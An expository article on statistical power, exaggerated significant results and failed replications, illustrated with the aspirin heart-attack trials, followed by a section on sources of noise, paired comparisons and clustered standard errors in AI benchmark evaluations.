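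Rosenthal replied that the display is appropriate only where a correlation is, and conceded that when outcomes are very lopsided, the relative risk or the difference in raw rates is a better measure. That concession seems to rule out the display for his own best-known example. His complaint about squared correlations is still valid, but the unsquared correlation doesn't help much here either. As with the polio vaccine, the rarity of the outcome keeps it low. If aspirin had prevented every heart attack, the correlation would have been only 0.093, just short of the 0.10 that Cohen labelled "small". Funder and Ozer prefer to judge an effect by comparing it with familiar ones or by its consequences. They list a correlation of 0.11 between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, which is three times the figure for aspirin, but preventing a heart attack matters more than relieving a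 runny nose.

### Was 22,000 too many?

If the investigators had known that aspirin would cut the rate of heart attacks from 1.71% to 0.94%, they would have needed about 3,500 physicians per group for 80% power at the two-sided 5% threshold. With a stricter threshold of three standard errors, they would have needed about 6,500 per group. The trial had about 11,000 per group, considerably more than either threshold required.

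But the investigators expected aspirin to reduce deaths by 20%, not heart attacks by 45%. Detecting a 20% reduction in heart attacks requires a much larger sample than detecting a 45% reduction. In the table, the heart attack rate without aspirin stays at 1.71%, and only the size of the effect changes.

| True reduction in heart attacks | Physicians per group for 80% power | Power with 11,000 per group |
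|---|---|---|
| 45% (as observed) | 3,500 | over 99% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 54% |
| 12% | 59,000 | 23% |

If aspirin prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the trial of 22,000 physicians had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the effect. With 3,500 per group, the chance would have been 21%. The sample was too small to reliably detect an effect on deaths, which the trial was meant to measure, and it would also have been too small for heart attacks if aspirin had worked only as well as expected. The observed effect on heart attacks was larger than expected, and the sample was more than big enough to detect it.

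### What later studies changed

In 1989 an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 6 to 2 to add preventing a first heart attack to aspirin's label. The agency did not act on the vote, because a smaller study of British doctors had found no significant effect. But three later trials also found fewer first heart attacks with aspirin. In 2002 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that reviews preventive medicine, advised that healthy people with more than a 6% risk of coronary disease over ten years should consider taking aspirin. A year later, pooled results from all five trials, with more than 55,000 participants, showed a 32% reduction in first heart attacks.

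The estimated benefit continued to shrink. Guirguis-Blake and colleagues pooled the clinical trials available by 2015 and found a relative risk of 0.78 for non-fatal heart attacks, compared with 0.59 in the Physicians' Health Study alone. In the largest of the pooled trials, which included almost 40,000 women, the relative risk was 1.01. USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) gives an odds ratio of 0.88 for low doses, which for an outcome this rare means a risk reduction of about 12%.

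Dose may partly explain the difference. The physicians took 325 mg every other day, while most later studies used 100 mg a day or less. In *Effects of aspirin on risks of vascular events and cancer*, Rothwell, Cook and colleagues (2018) reanalysed individual patients' data and found that low doses prevented cardiovascular events only in people who weighed less than 70 kg, while higher doses worked only in heavier people. About 80% of the men weighed 70 kg or more, so low doses would not have helped most of them. This explanation is not established, however. Guirguis-Blake and colleagues found that dose did not clearly account for the differences between studies, and USPSTF reports similar benefits across all doses.

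The later studies also recorded enough cardiovascular deaths, which the physicians' trial had not. The 11 trials in the 2016 review recorded 1,753, about twice the 880 that the original plan called for. The pooled relative risk was 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.03. Aspirin may prevent a few cardiovascular deaths in people without heart disease, or none, but a 20% reduction now looks very unlikely. An analysis that followed the physicians for seven more years did find about 20% fewer cardiovascular deaths among those who took aspirin. By then they were choosing for themselves whether to take it, so the difference may reflect who chose aspirin rather than its effect.

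As the estimated benefit fell, the harms became clearer. According to USPSTF, low-dose aspirin raises the odds of major bleeding in the stomach or gut by 58% and of bleeding inside the skull by 31%. The same percentage increase causes more extra bleeds in older people, who bleed more often to begin with. Topol, in *The Lowdown on Low-Dose Aspirin for Primary Prevention*, describes ASPREE, a large trial in older adults with an average age of 74. It recorded 8.6 major bleeds per 1,000 people per year with aspirin and 6.2 without, an excess of 2.4. In the Physicians' Health Study, aspirin had prevented about 1.85 heart attacks per 1,000 men per year. The two groups were very different, and a bleed is not equivalent to a heart attack, but even a small increase in harm can offset a benefit that small. ASPREE found no significant reduction in cardiovascular events, and deaths from all causes were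 14% higher with aspirin.

In 2016, the USPSTF still recommended aspirin for people in their fifties with a raised cardiovascular risk and no increased risk of bleeding. Since 2022 it has advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking aspirin, and has left the decision to individuals aged 40 to 59 whose ten-year cardiovascular risk is at least 10%. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the American College of Cardiology's 2026 statement reserves preventive aspirin for people aged 40 to 70 who have a very high risk of heart disease and a low risk of bleeding. None of this applies to people who have already had a heart attack or stroke. Low-dose aspirin is still standard advice for them, according to the FactCheck.org article *Trump's Aspirin Use and Doctors' Recommendations* (2026).

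## Why do repeats of a real small effect often fail?

Scientists usually check a surprising result by repeating the experiment. But a repeat can easily miss a small effect, and many researchers then conclude that the original result was wrong. In *Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology* (1991), the statistician Jessica Utts describes testing this on a seminar audience in California. She showed them the heart attack figures from the Physicians' Health Study and two invented repeats of the study, and asked which repeat was more successful.

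| Study | Heart attacks with aspirin | Heart attacks with placebo | Ratio of rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 104 of 11,037 (0.94%) | 189 of 11,034 (1.71%) | 0.55 | under 0.00001 |
| Smaller repeat | 11 of 1,167 (0.94%) | 19 of 1,109 (1.71%) | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Larger repeat | 20 of 2,334 (0.86%) | 48 of 2,218 (2.16%) | 0.40 | 0.0003 |

The audience chose the larger repeat, and Utts thought most journal editors would do the same because its p-value is significant. The smaller repeat has almost exactly the same rates as the original study, and misses significance only because it has about a tenth as many participants as the original. If aspirin works exactly as well as it did in the original study, a repeat of that size has about 36% power, so nearly two thirds of such repeats would fail to reach significance. Adding the smaller repeat's data to the original slightly strengthens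 the case for aspirin, raising the difference from 5.0 to 5.25 standard errors.

Utts also points out that the larger repeat's ratio lies outside the original's 95% confidence interval. This test is slightly too strict because it ignores the random error in the repeat. When the error in both studies is included, the two ratios differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The audience was also partly right, because the larger repeat is better evidence that aspirin has an effect, even though its estimate of the effect's size is further from the original's.

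Something similar happened in two real trials of aspirin, published in the same week. The American investigators had planned theirs as a much larger companion to the British one. *Randomised trial of prophylactic daily aspirin in British male doctors* (Peto, Gray and colleagues, 1988) reports the British trial, which studied 5,139 healthy men for six years, using a dose of 500 mg a day. DeMets and Hennekens give the reduction in non-fatal heart attacks as 42% ± 9% in the American trial and 3% ± 19% in the British one, and recall that the contrast considerably confused doctors and the public.

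If those margins are standard errors, as is usual in such summaries, the British 95% interval runs from a 40% reduction in heart attacks to a 34% increase, so the British study did not show that aspirin fails to prevent them. If aspirin prevented a third of heart attacks, a study with that margin would have had only about 41% power. The difference between the two studies' estimates was 39 points, with a standard error of 21, which is not significant (p-value about 6%).

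### Pooling and counting

The leaders of the two studies combined their results and found a 33% ± 9% reduction. Combining the results of separate studies is called meta-analysis. In the simplest method, each estimate is weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error:

pooled estimate = (d₁/SE₁² + d₂/SE₂²) / (1/SE₁² + 1/SE₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two estimates. The American study gets about 4.5 times (361/81) as much weight as the British one, close to the ratio of their numbers of participants. The formula gives a reduction of 35% with a standard error of 8%. The published figures differ slightly, presumably because the investigators used the heart attack counts instead of rounded percentages.

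This method uses all the data, but it assumes that both studies measured the same effect. The British doctors took about three times as much aspirin per day as the Americans, so if the effect depends on dose, the pooled figure is an average of two different effects.

Vote counting, which considers only whether each study's result was significant, would score the two studies as one for aspirin and one against. Utts cites work by the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showing that this method can become less reliable as studies accumulate. Suppose researchers run many repeats the size of Utts's smaller study, each with 36% power, and conclude that aspirin works only if more than half are significant. They reach the right answer 36% of the time with one repeat, 25% of the time with five repeats, and only 7% of the time with 25 repeats, because the share of significant results gets closer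 to 36% as repeats are added. If they pool the data instead, five repeats give them about 95% power.

Utts gave the same audience another puzzle. Two professors each want to show that people succeed at some task more often than the 25% expected by chance. Professor A teaches large classes. He runs two studies of 100 students each and gets 33 successes in the first (one-sided p = 0.04) and 36 in the second (p = 0.009). Professor B teaches small classes and runs ten studies, with 200 students in all. She gets 71 successes to his 69, and her combined p-value is 0.0006 to his 0.0017. Yet about 20 people in the audience thought that Professor A had demonstrated his theory, and only one thought that Professor B had.

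Professor B's handicap is the size of her classes. If the true success rate is 35%, a class of 20, her average, has about a 24% chance of giving a significant result, while a class of 100 has about a 70% chance. (Utts devised the puzzle for a dispute over telepathy experiments, in which the existence of any effect is itself in question.)

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found the same habit of mind among their colleagues twenty years earlier. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), they described an investigator who tests 15 people and reports a significant t of 2.46, where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A second investigator repeats the study with another 15 people and gets a non-significant effect in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman asked how high the second t could be and still count as a failure to replicate. Most respondents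 regarded 1.70 as a failure. Yet pooling the two samples gives a t of about 3.00, so the "failed" repeat strengthens the evidence for the effect.

They also asked what a student should do after an experiment on 40 animals gives a t of 2.70 and a repeat with 20 animals gives 1.24. Even if the second sample had the same average and spread as the first, its t would be only 1.88, because it is half the size. The most popular answer, from 30 respondents, was to try to explain the difference between the two groups. But that difference has a t of only 0.53, so it is probably due to chance.

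Tversky and Kahneman attributed these answers to a belief that even small samples closely resemble the population they come from. Respondents also considered a study of 20 people with a result 2.23 standard errors from zero, and estimated the chance that a new group of 10 would give a significant result by itself. Their median estimate was 85%. A reasonable estimate is 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

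Tversky and Kahneman therefore advised that a repeat should often be larger than the original. They calculated that the student with 40 animals and a t of 2.70 needs about 50 animals for a 90% chance of success. If the original t had been 2.20, the student would need about 75. Both figures assume that the original study measured the effect correctly, which is optimistic if people want to repeat the study because its result was significant.

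### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose a thousand laboratories each toss the 52% coin 800 times. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so each laboratory has about 20% power. The average score across all the laboratories is very close to 52%. But a score must reach about 53.5% to be significant, so a laboratory can detect the bias towards heads only if it measures a bias at least 1.7 times as large as the real one.

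About 205 of the laboratories get a significant result. Roughly one of these results is in the wrong direction, towards tails. The others have an average score of about 54.5%, which implies a bias of 4.5 points instead of 2. The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting the significant results, and no laboratory has done anything wrong. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will believe the bias is more than twice its real size.

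The exaggeration also leads people to plan repeats that are too small. Someone who reads that the coin lands heads 54.5% of the time will calculate that 970 tosses give 80% power to confirm it. But 970 tosses give only 24% power to detect the real bias, so the repeat will probably be non-significant, and the original will look like a fluke even though the coin is biased.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, name two ways a significant result can mislead. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. A Type M (magnitude) error is a significant estimate that overstates the size of the effect. They measure this overstatement by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates (ignoring their sign) divided by the true effect. For the 52% coin, both problems shrink quickly as power rises.

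| Tosses | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 5.9 | 13% |
| 800 | 20% | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 2,500 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 4,900 | 80% | 1.1 | about one in a million |

The last two columns depend only on the power and the threshold, so they apply to any estimate that follows a bell curve. Gelman and Carlin conclude that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it is below about 10%.

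Some real studies have power that low. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, a difference of 8 percentage points (p = 0.015). But research on the sex ratio at birth rarely finds differences of more than about 1 point, and the survey's standard error was 3.3 points. If the true difference is 1 point, the survey had about 6% power, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average. If the true difference is 0.3 points, the sign would be wrong about 40% of the time. These calculations suggest that people should be less impressed by a significant result from a small, noisy study, though Gelman and Carlin say that many are especially impressed by one, as if the researchers had succeeded against the odds.

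The calculation requires a guess at the true effect that comes from outside the study. If researchers use the study's own estimate and it is exaggerated, the study will look well powered. Published estimates from earlier studies are also risky, because they may be exaggerated for the same reason. Gelman and Carlin advise trying a range of plausible effects.

In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and his co-authors accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates, but they prefer other tools to Type S and Type M errors. These include an estimate corrected for the selection and the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant (3.5 points for 800 tosses). They would test whether the effect exceeds some minimum size instead of focusing on wrong signs. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical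 tool"*, also calls sign errors conceptually incoherent and criticizes Gelman for describing the value of his measures as rhetorical. In a reply printed under the post, Gelman regrets the word. He still recommends the measures for regular use, though he seldom needs them himself because he seldom selects results by significance.

Researchers can compute the critical effect size without guessing the true effect. If it is larger than any effect that seems plausible, a significant result must be an exaggeration. But estimating how large the exaggeration is likely to be requires a guess about the true effect.

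### How weak are real studies?

Researchers can estimate the typical strength of effects from thousands of studies at once instead of guessing it for each study. van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) did this in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, using 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical evidence. They divided each trial's estimated effect on the main outcome by its standard error. The result, called the z-score, is the true effect measured in standard errors plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They didn't know the true effect in any single trial, but they knew the amount of noise, so they could subtract it from the overall spread of z-scores and estimate how the true effects are distributed.

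They estimate that the median clinical trial had only 13% power to detect the true effect of its treatment, and that only 12% of trials reached 80% power. Investigators usually plan for 80% or 90% power, but they calculate it for the effect they hope to find rather than the true one. The p-values in the database support these low estimates. If trials had 80% power, about a quarter of p-values would be below 0.0005, but only about 11% are below even the looser threshold of 0.001.

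Van Zwet and colleagues used the same distribution to work out what a given p-value implies for a typical clinical trial. The repeat in the last column has the same size and the same true effect as the original.

| p-value | Median exaggeration | Estimate has the right sign | Repeat is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 95% | 37% |
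| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 99% | 58% |
| below 0.001 | 1.16 | almost 100% | 86% |

A clinical trial with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 therefore probably has the direction of the effect right, but an exact repeat would be significant only 37% of the time. In a quarter of such trials, the estimate is at least 2.8 times the true effect. The top row shows that results just short of significance exaggerate too. When most true effects are small compared with the noise, some of the size of any fairly large estimate is probably due to luck, whether or not the result is significant.

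These are averages over a very mixed collection, and large late-stage studies do better. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020), an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, estimates that a just-significant result exaggerates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) covers only 178 placebo comparisons from phase 3 studies, the large tests that usually come before a drug's approval. For those, the correction factor for a just-significant result is only 1.15.

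The original aspirin result belongs in the bottom row of the table, so its 45% reduction in heart attacks should be divided by 1.16, which gives about 39%. The true correction may be larger, because the table covers main outcomes and heart attacks were a secondary one. The 39% figure is still well above the pooled estimates in *Aspirin for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Events*, which were 14% overall and 29% among men, so ordinary exaggeration probably explains only part of the decline in aspirin's estimated benefit.

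Low power is also common outside clinical trials. In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues estimated the median power of neuroscience studies at 21%, using 49 meta-analyses from 2011. They took each meta-analysis's pooled estimate as the true effect and calculated the power of its median-sized study to detect that effect. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, repeated the calculation for all 730 individual studies and got a similar median, 23%. But power varied widely. The median was 11% for studies linking particular genes to disorders (almost a third of the total), 32% for brain imaging and 50% for psychology, and some individual studies had very high power.

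Nord and colleagues also question what low power means when there may be no effect. If there is none, the chance of a significant result is 5% however large the study is. One of the meta-analyses found no link between a gene variant and multiple sclerosis, and the calculation gave 5% power both to its largest study, with more than 3,000 people, and to its smallest, with fewer than 150. That result doesn't show that the larger study was too small. The 13% figure for clinical trials needs the same caution, because some of those treatments probably do almost nothing.

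Leaving out the meta-analyses that found no significant effect raises median power in neuroscience from 23% to 30%. The increase can be larger in other fields. *Low statistical power in biomedical science* reports median power between 9% and 30% for studies of 12 diseases, but between 22% and 77% when only significant meta-analyses are included. For Alzheimer's disease, the median rises from 9% to 36%. These higher figures probably overstate power, because leaving out non-significant meta-analyses discards some real but small effects. Journals' preference for significant results also inflates the pooled effect estimates, so Nord and colleagues treat their own power figures as upper bounds.

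Another reply to Button and colleagues, which Nord and colleagues also mention, was that small studies are not necessarily a poor use of resources, because each additional participant adds less information than the one before. This diminishing return follows from the square-root law, and small studies can contribute to a precise pooled estimate. But they do so reliably only if researchers publish them whatever their p-values, because pooling only the significant ones still exaggerates the effect.

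## Where does the noise in an AI evaluation score come from?

An AI model can answer the same question a thousand times with no memory of its earlier attempts, and it will often be right on some attempts and wrong on others. Evaluators can therefore measure how much the result varies by chance between attempts. Medical researchers cannot isolate this variation, because they cannot undo five years of aspirin and see whether the same patient has a heart attack the second time. But repeated attempts also make it harder to say how many trials an evaluation contains.

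If a model answers 100 questions ten times each, it produces 1,000 answers, but it will probably get a question that is too hard for it wrong all ten times. The 1,000 answers therefore provide far less evidence about how well the model handles questions of this kind than 1,000 independent trials would.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Suppose a model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and that half of all possible questions are easy. Its true success rate is 60%. In an evaluation with 100 randomly chosen questions, the number of easy ones typically differs from 50 by about 5. Each easy question that replaces a hard one raises the expected score by 0.6 points, so data noise, the variation due to which questions are chosen, typically moves the score by about 3 points.

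The score would vary even if the questions stayed the same, because the model does not always give the same answer. This variation is called prediction noise. A single answer has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on an easy question and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on a hard one, or 0.15 on average. Over 100 questions, that gives a standard error of 3.9 points.

By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

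total variance = variance of the success rates across questions + average variance of an answer to a given question

The success rate on each type of question is 0.3 away from the average, so the first part is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24. That equals p(1 − p) for a success rate of 60%. For right-or-wrong answers, the ordinary formula applied to a single run therefore includes both kinds of noise, but it cannot separate them. Miller derived this split for AI evaluations, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gave the two parts the names used here.

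Repeating the evaluation reduces only the prediction noise. With n questions and K runs of each,

variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the data variance 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

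A common mistake is to pool all the answers as if each were an independent trial. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend a confidence interval that does this, although they give the correct variance formula later in the paper. They ran 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, 64 times each with most models. Differences between questions accounted for between 50% and 71% of the variance in single answers. At 60%, the correct standard error is about six times the pooled one.

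That share is an intraclass correlation, the proportion of variance that lies between groups. Here, each group is the set of answers to one question. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. A single run of right-or-wrong answers has the same total variance, p(1 − p), however it divides between the two kinds of noise, so Mustahsan and colleagues seem wrong to argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. A low intraclass correlation means that the model is inconsistent, which may matter to its users, but it also means that repeated runs can remove more of the noise.

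### Accuracy on which questions?

Whether the error bar should include data noise depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on all questions similar to those. Only generalised accuracy is subject to data noise.

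The table gives the standard errors for the model with easy and hard questions, in percentage points.

| Runs of each of 100 questions | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy | All answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The pooled figure is too large for benchmark accuracy in every row, and too small for generalised accuracy whenever there is more than one run. The error for benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero with more runs, so any two models whose true rates on these questions differ at all will eventually differ significantly. The error for generalised accuracy never falls below 3 points, however many runs there are.

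Wang's example is a test of 100 true-or-false questions, on which model A always gets the same 50 right and model B always gets the same 52 right, so B is certainly better on this test. But if each model's correct answers are scattered at random over the questions, the difference between their scores on a fresh set of 100 has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if B's true rate is 2 points higher, A would score higher on more than a third of such sets. According to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The summary illustrates this with results from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test.

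Benchmark accuracy is sometimes the right target. Wang mentions driving-theory tests with public questions, where the aim is to learn those particular questions, and important unsolved problems, where solving even one would matter. But people usually read a benchmark score as a sign of some wider ability, so they need generalised accuracy. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Most benchmark builders write or select questions by hand, so it is unclear exactly which population their questions represent, and a standard error does not measure the difference between that population and the tasks a user cares about.

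Rerunning a benchmark and reporting the spread of the scores captures only prediction noise. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools, and ran each setup ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then tried different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve about 16% of the tasks every time, 47% never, and the other 37% in some attempts but not others.

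The scores of that agent's runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the total standard error of one run is about 2.1 points for a success rate of 34.4% on 500 tasks. An error bar based on the reruns would therefore leave out roughly half the variance. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Those intervals are reasonable for accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks, but too narrow for command-line ability in general.

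### Mixed models

AI 800-3 also proposes a different way to estimate generalised accuracy, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of a correct answer, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The model is called "mixed" because it estimates each ability as a separate fixed number but treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, usually one that follows a bell curve. The analysis estimates the spread of that curve, which describes the unseen questions as well as those in the benchmark.

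Researchers choose random effects to fit what groups of answers have in common, such as a paper or a prompt. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, using a fixed effect for each model and each question and a random effect for each paper. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random effect, so that repeated answers to the same prompt do not count as independent evidence.

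In NIST's tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals because they assume more about the data. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and that the narrower intervals depend on the mixed model being well specified. One possible problem is a question that no AI model ever answers correctly, because its difficulty is effectively infinite and so doesn't fit a bell curve.

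Mixed models also show where the variance comes from. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. One task has questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. More runs would therefore reduce the noise in the logic score more than in the table score, and the reverse is true of more questions. For GPQA-Diamond, the estimated question difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

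A mixed model does not always change the conclusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) first compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers by averaging the results for each paper, then repeated the analysis with a mixed model. About a quarter of the variance was between papers. In both analyses, the AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer but made more factual errors.

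### What happens when two models answer the same questions

Repeated runs do not reduce data noise, but most evaluations compare models, and a paired comparison, which compares two models question by question, largely cancels it out of the difference in scores. This works because models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores. Prediction noise does not cancel, because the two models' random errors are independent.

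Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many evaluations. The total noise turned out to be easy to predict. For most evaluations, the standard error of the difference between two models with similar scores was close to the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large. For two agents that each solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, the rule gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so a difference must reach about 4.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. Readers can calculate this from published scores alone.

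The rule follows from how success rates vary across questions. Wang found that they roughly follow a U-shaped curve, with many questions that a model nearly always gets right and many that it nearly always gets wrong. Wang models this curve as a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which splits the variance of a single answer equally between data noise and prediction noise. If two models have the same success rate on every question, the data noise cancels when their scores are subtracted, and each model contributes prediction noise of p(1 − p)/2. The variance of the difference on each question is therefore p(1 − p), the same as the variance of a single model's answer.

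Real models are not that similar, so some data noise remains in the difference, but Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise typically contributed less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it contributed about a sixth as much. Averaging over repeated runs can therefore make a paired comparison much more sensitive. The next section covers how many runs are worth doing.

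Averaging five answers to each question still leaves a fifth of the variance from prediction noise, and an analyst who doesn't subtract it will count it as data noise, the smaller part of the total. On MATH500, this mistake threw off the estimated data variance by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Both findings have exceptions. When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, their errors are closer to independent and the total noise is higher than the rule predicts. At low sampling temperatures, which make a model's answers less random, data noise can be the larger part. All of Wang's data come from tests that score correctness, so the rule may not hold for other evaluations, such as those that measure how often a model behaves deceptively. Wang also assumes that questions are drawn independently, which isn't true of many benchmarks.

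### Clustering and the design effect

Questions often share a source, such as a reading passage or a template, and a model that does poorly on the source will tend to get several of them wrong. Suppose a test has two passages with two questions about each, and a model gets both questions right on one passage and both wrong on the other. The formula for four independent trials gives a standard error of 25 points. But the second question about each passage added no information, so there were effectively only two trials, and the standard error should be 35 points.

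Clustered standard errors correct for this. Miller starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If both scores are above average or both are below, the product is positive and the standard error grows. In the four-question example, the extra term equals the ordinary variance, so the total variance doubles and the standard error is 35 points.

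For Anthropic's models, this correction roughly tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP. It multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

When all clusters have the same size m, a short formula gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

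design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here the groups are clusters of questions. The design effect rises from 1, when the correlation is 0, to m, when the correlation is 1 and each cluster counts as a single trial. The MGSM result corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28, so its 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. The same formula applies to repeated runs, where the answers to one question form a cluster, so pooling them as if they were independent understates the error.

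Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many math word problems from each template, to test the effect of clustering. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty levels fixed but changing the number of templates, and measured how much a small model's score varied between sets.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score | The same after resampling whole templates |
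|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

All four rows use 100 problems, and the ordinary intervals have almost the same width in each. But with only ten templates, the intervals miss the true score about half the time. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so Qiu learned little more from a second variant of a template. With 20 templates, going from five variants of each to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

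With ten variants per template, the standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.5, while the design-effect formula predicts 2.8. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but GSM-Symbolic has only 250, so a set that uses 100 of them covers much of the pool and varies less than the formula predicts. After Qiu corrected for this, the formula predicted a factor of 3.49 on questions set aside for checking, where the measured factor was 3.52.

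The last column of the table shows the limits of correcting for clustering afterwards. The method, which is related to clustered standard errors, recalculates the score many times from randomly redrawn templates, so it is unreliable when there are few templates. On SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are the 12 software repositories that supplied the tasks, the method's intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time for 40 tasks from two repositories, and never for 40 tasks from one. Qiu got much better results by taking the intraclass correlation from earlier evaluations and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly.

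Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, with a typical correlation of 0.034, but the benchmark averages about 42 tasks per repository, so the formula gives a design effect of about 2.4. Estimating how an agent would do on other repositories therefore requires a standard error at least 1.5 times the ordinary one. The correction is unnecessary for someone interested only in the benchmark's 12 repositories.

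A high intraclass correlation does not prove that questions share a source. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found an intraclass correlation of 0.40, even though the groups were not based on shared templates or passages. Scores varied widely when each draw took all its problems from a few groups, but not when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

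### Why not turn down the temperature?

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce prediction noise. The temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature can turn prediction noise into data noise, which repeated runs cannot remove.

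Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if it was below. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance triples to 1/4. The total for one run is unchanged, but the evaluator can no longer reduce any of it by averaging repeated answers to the same question.

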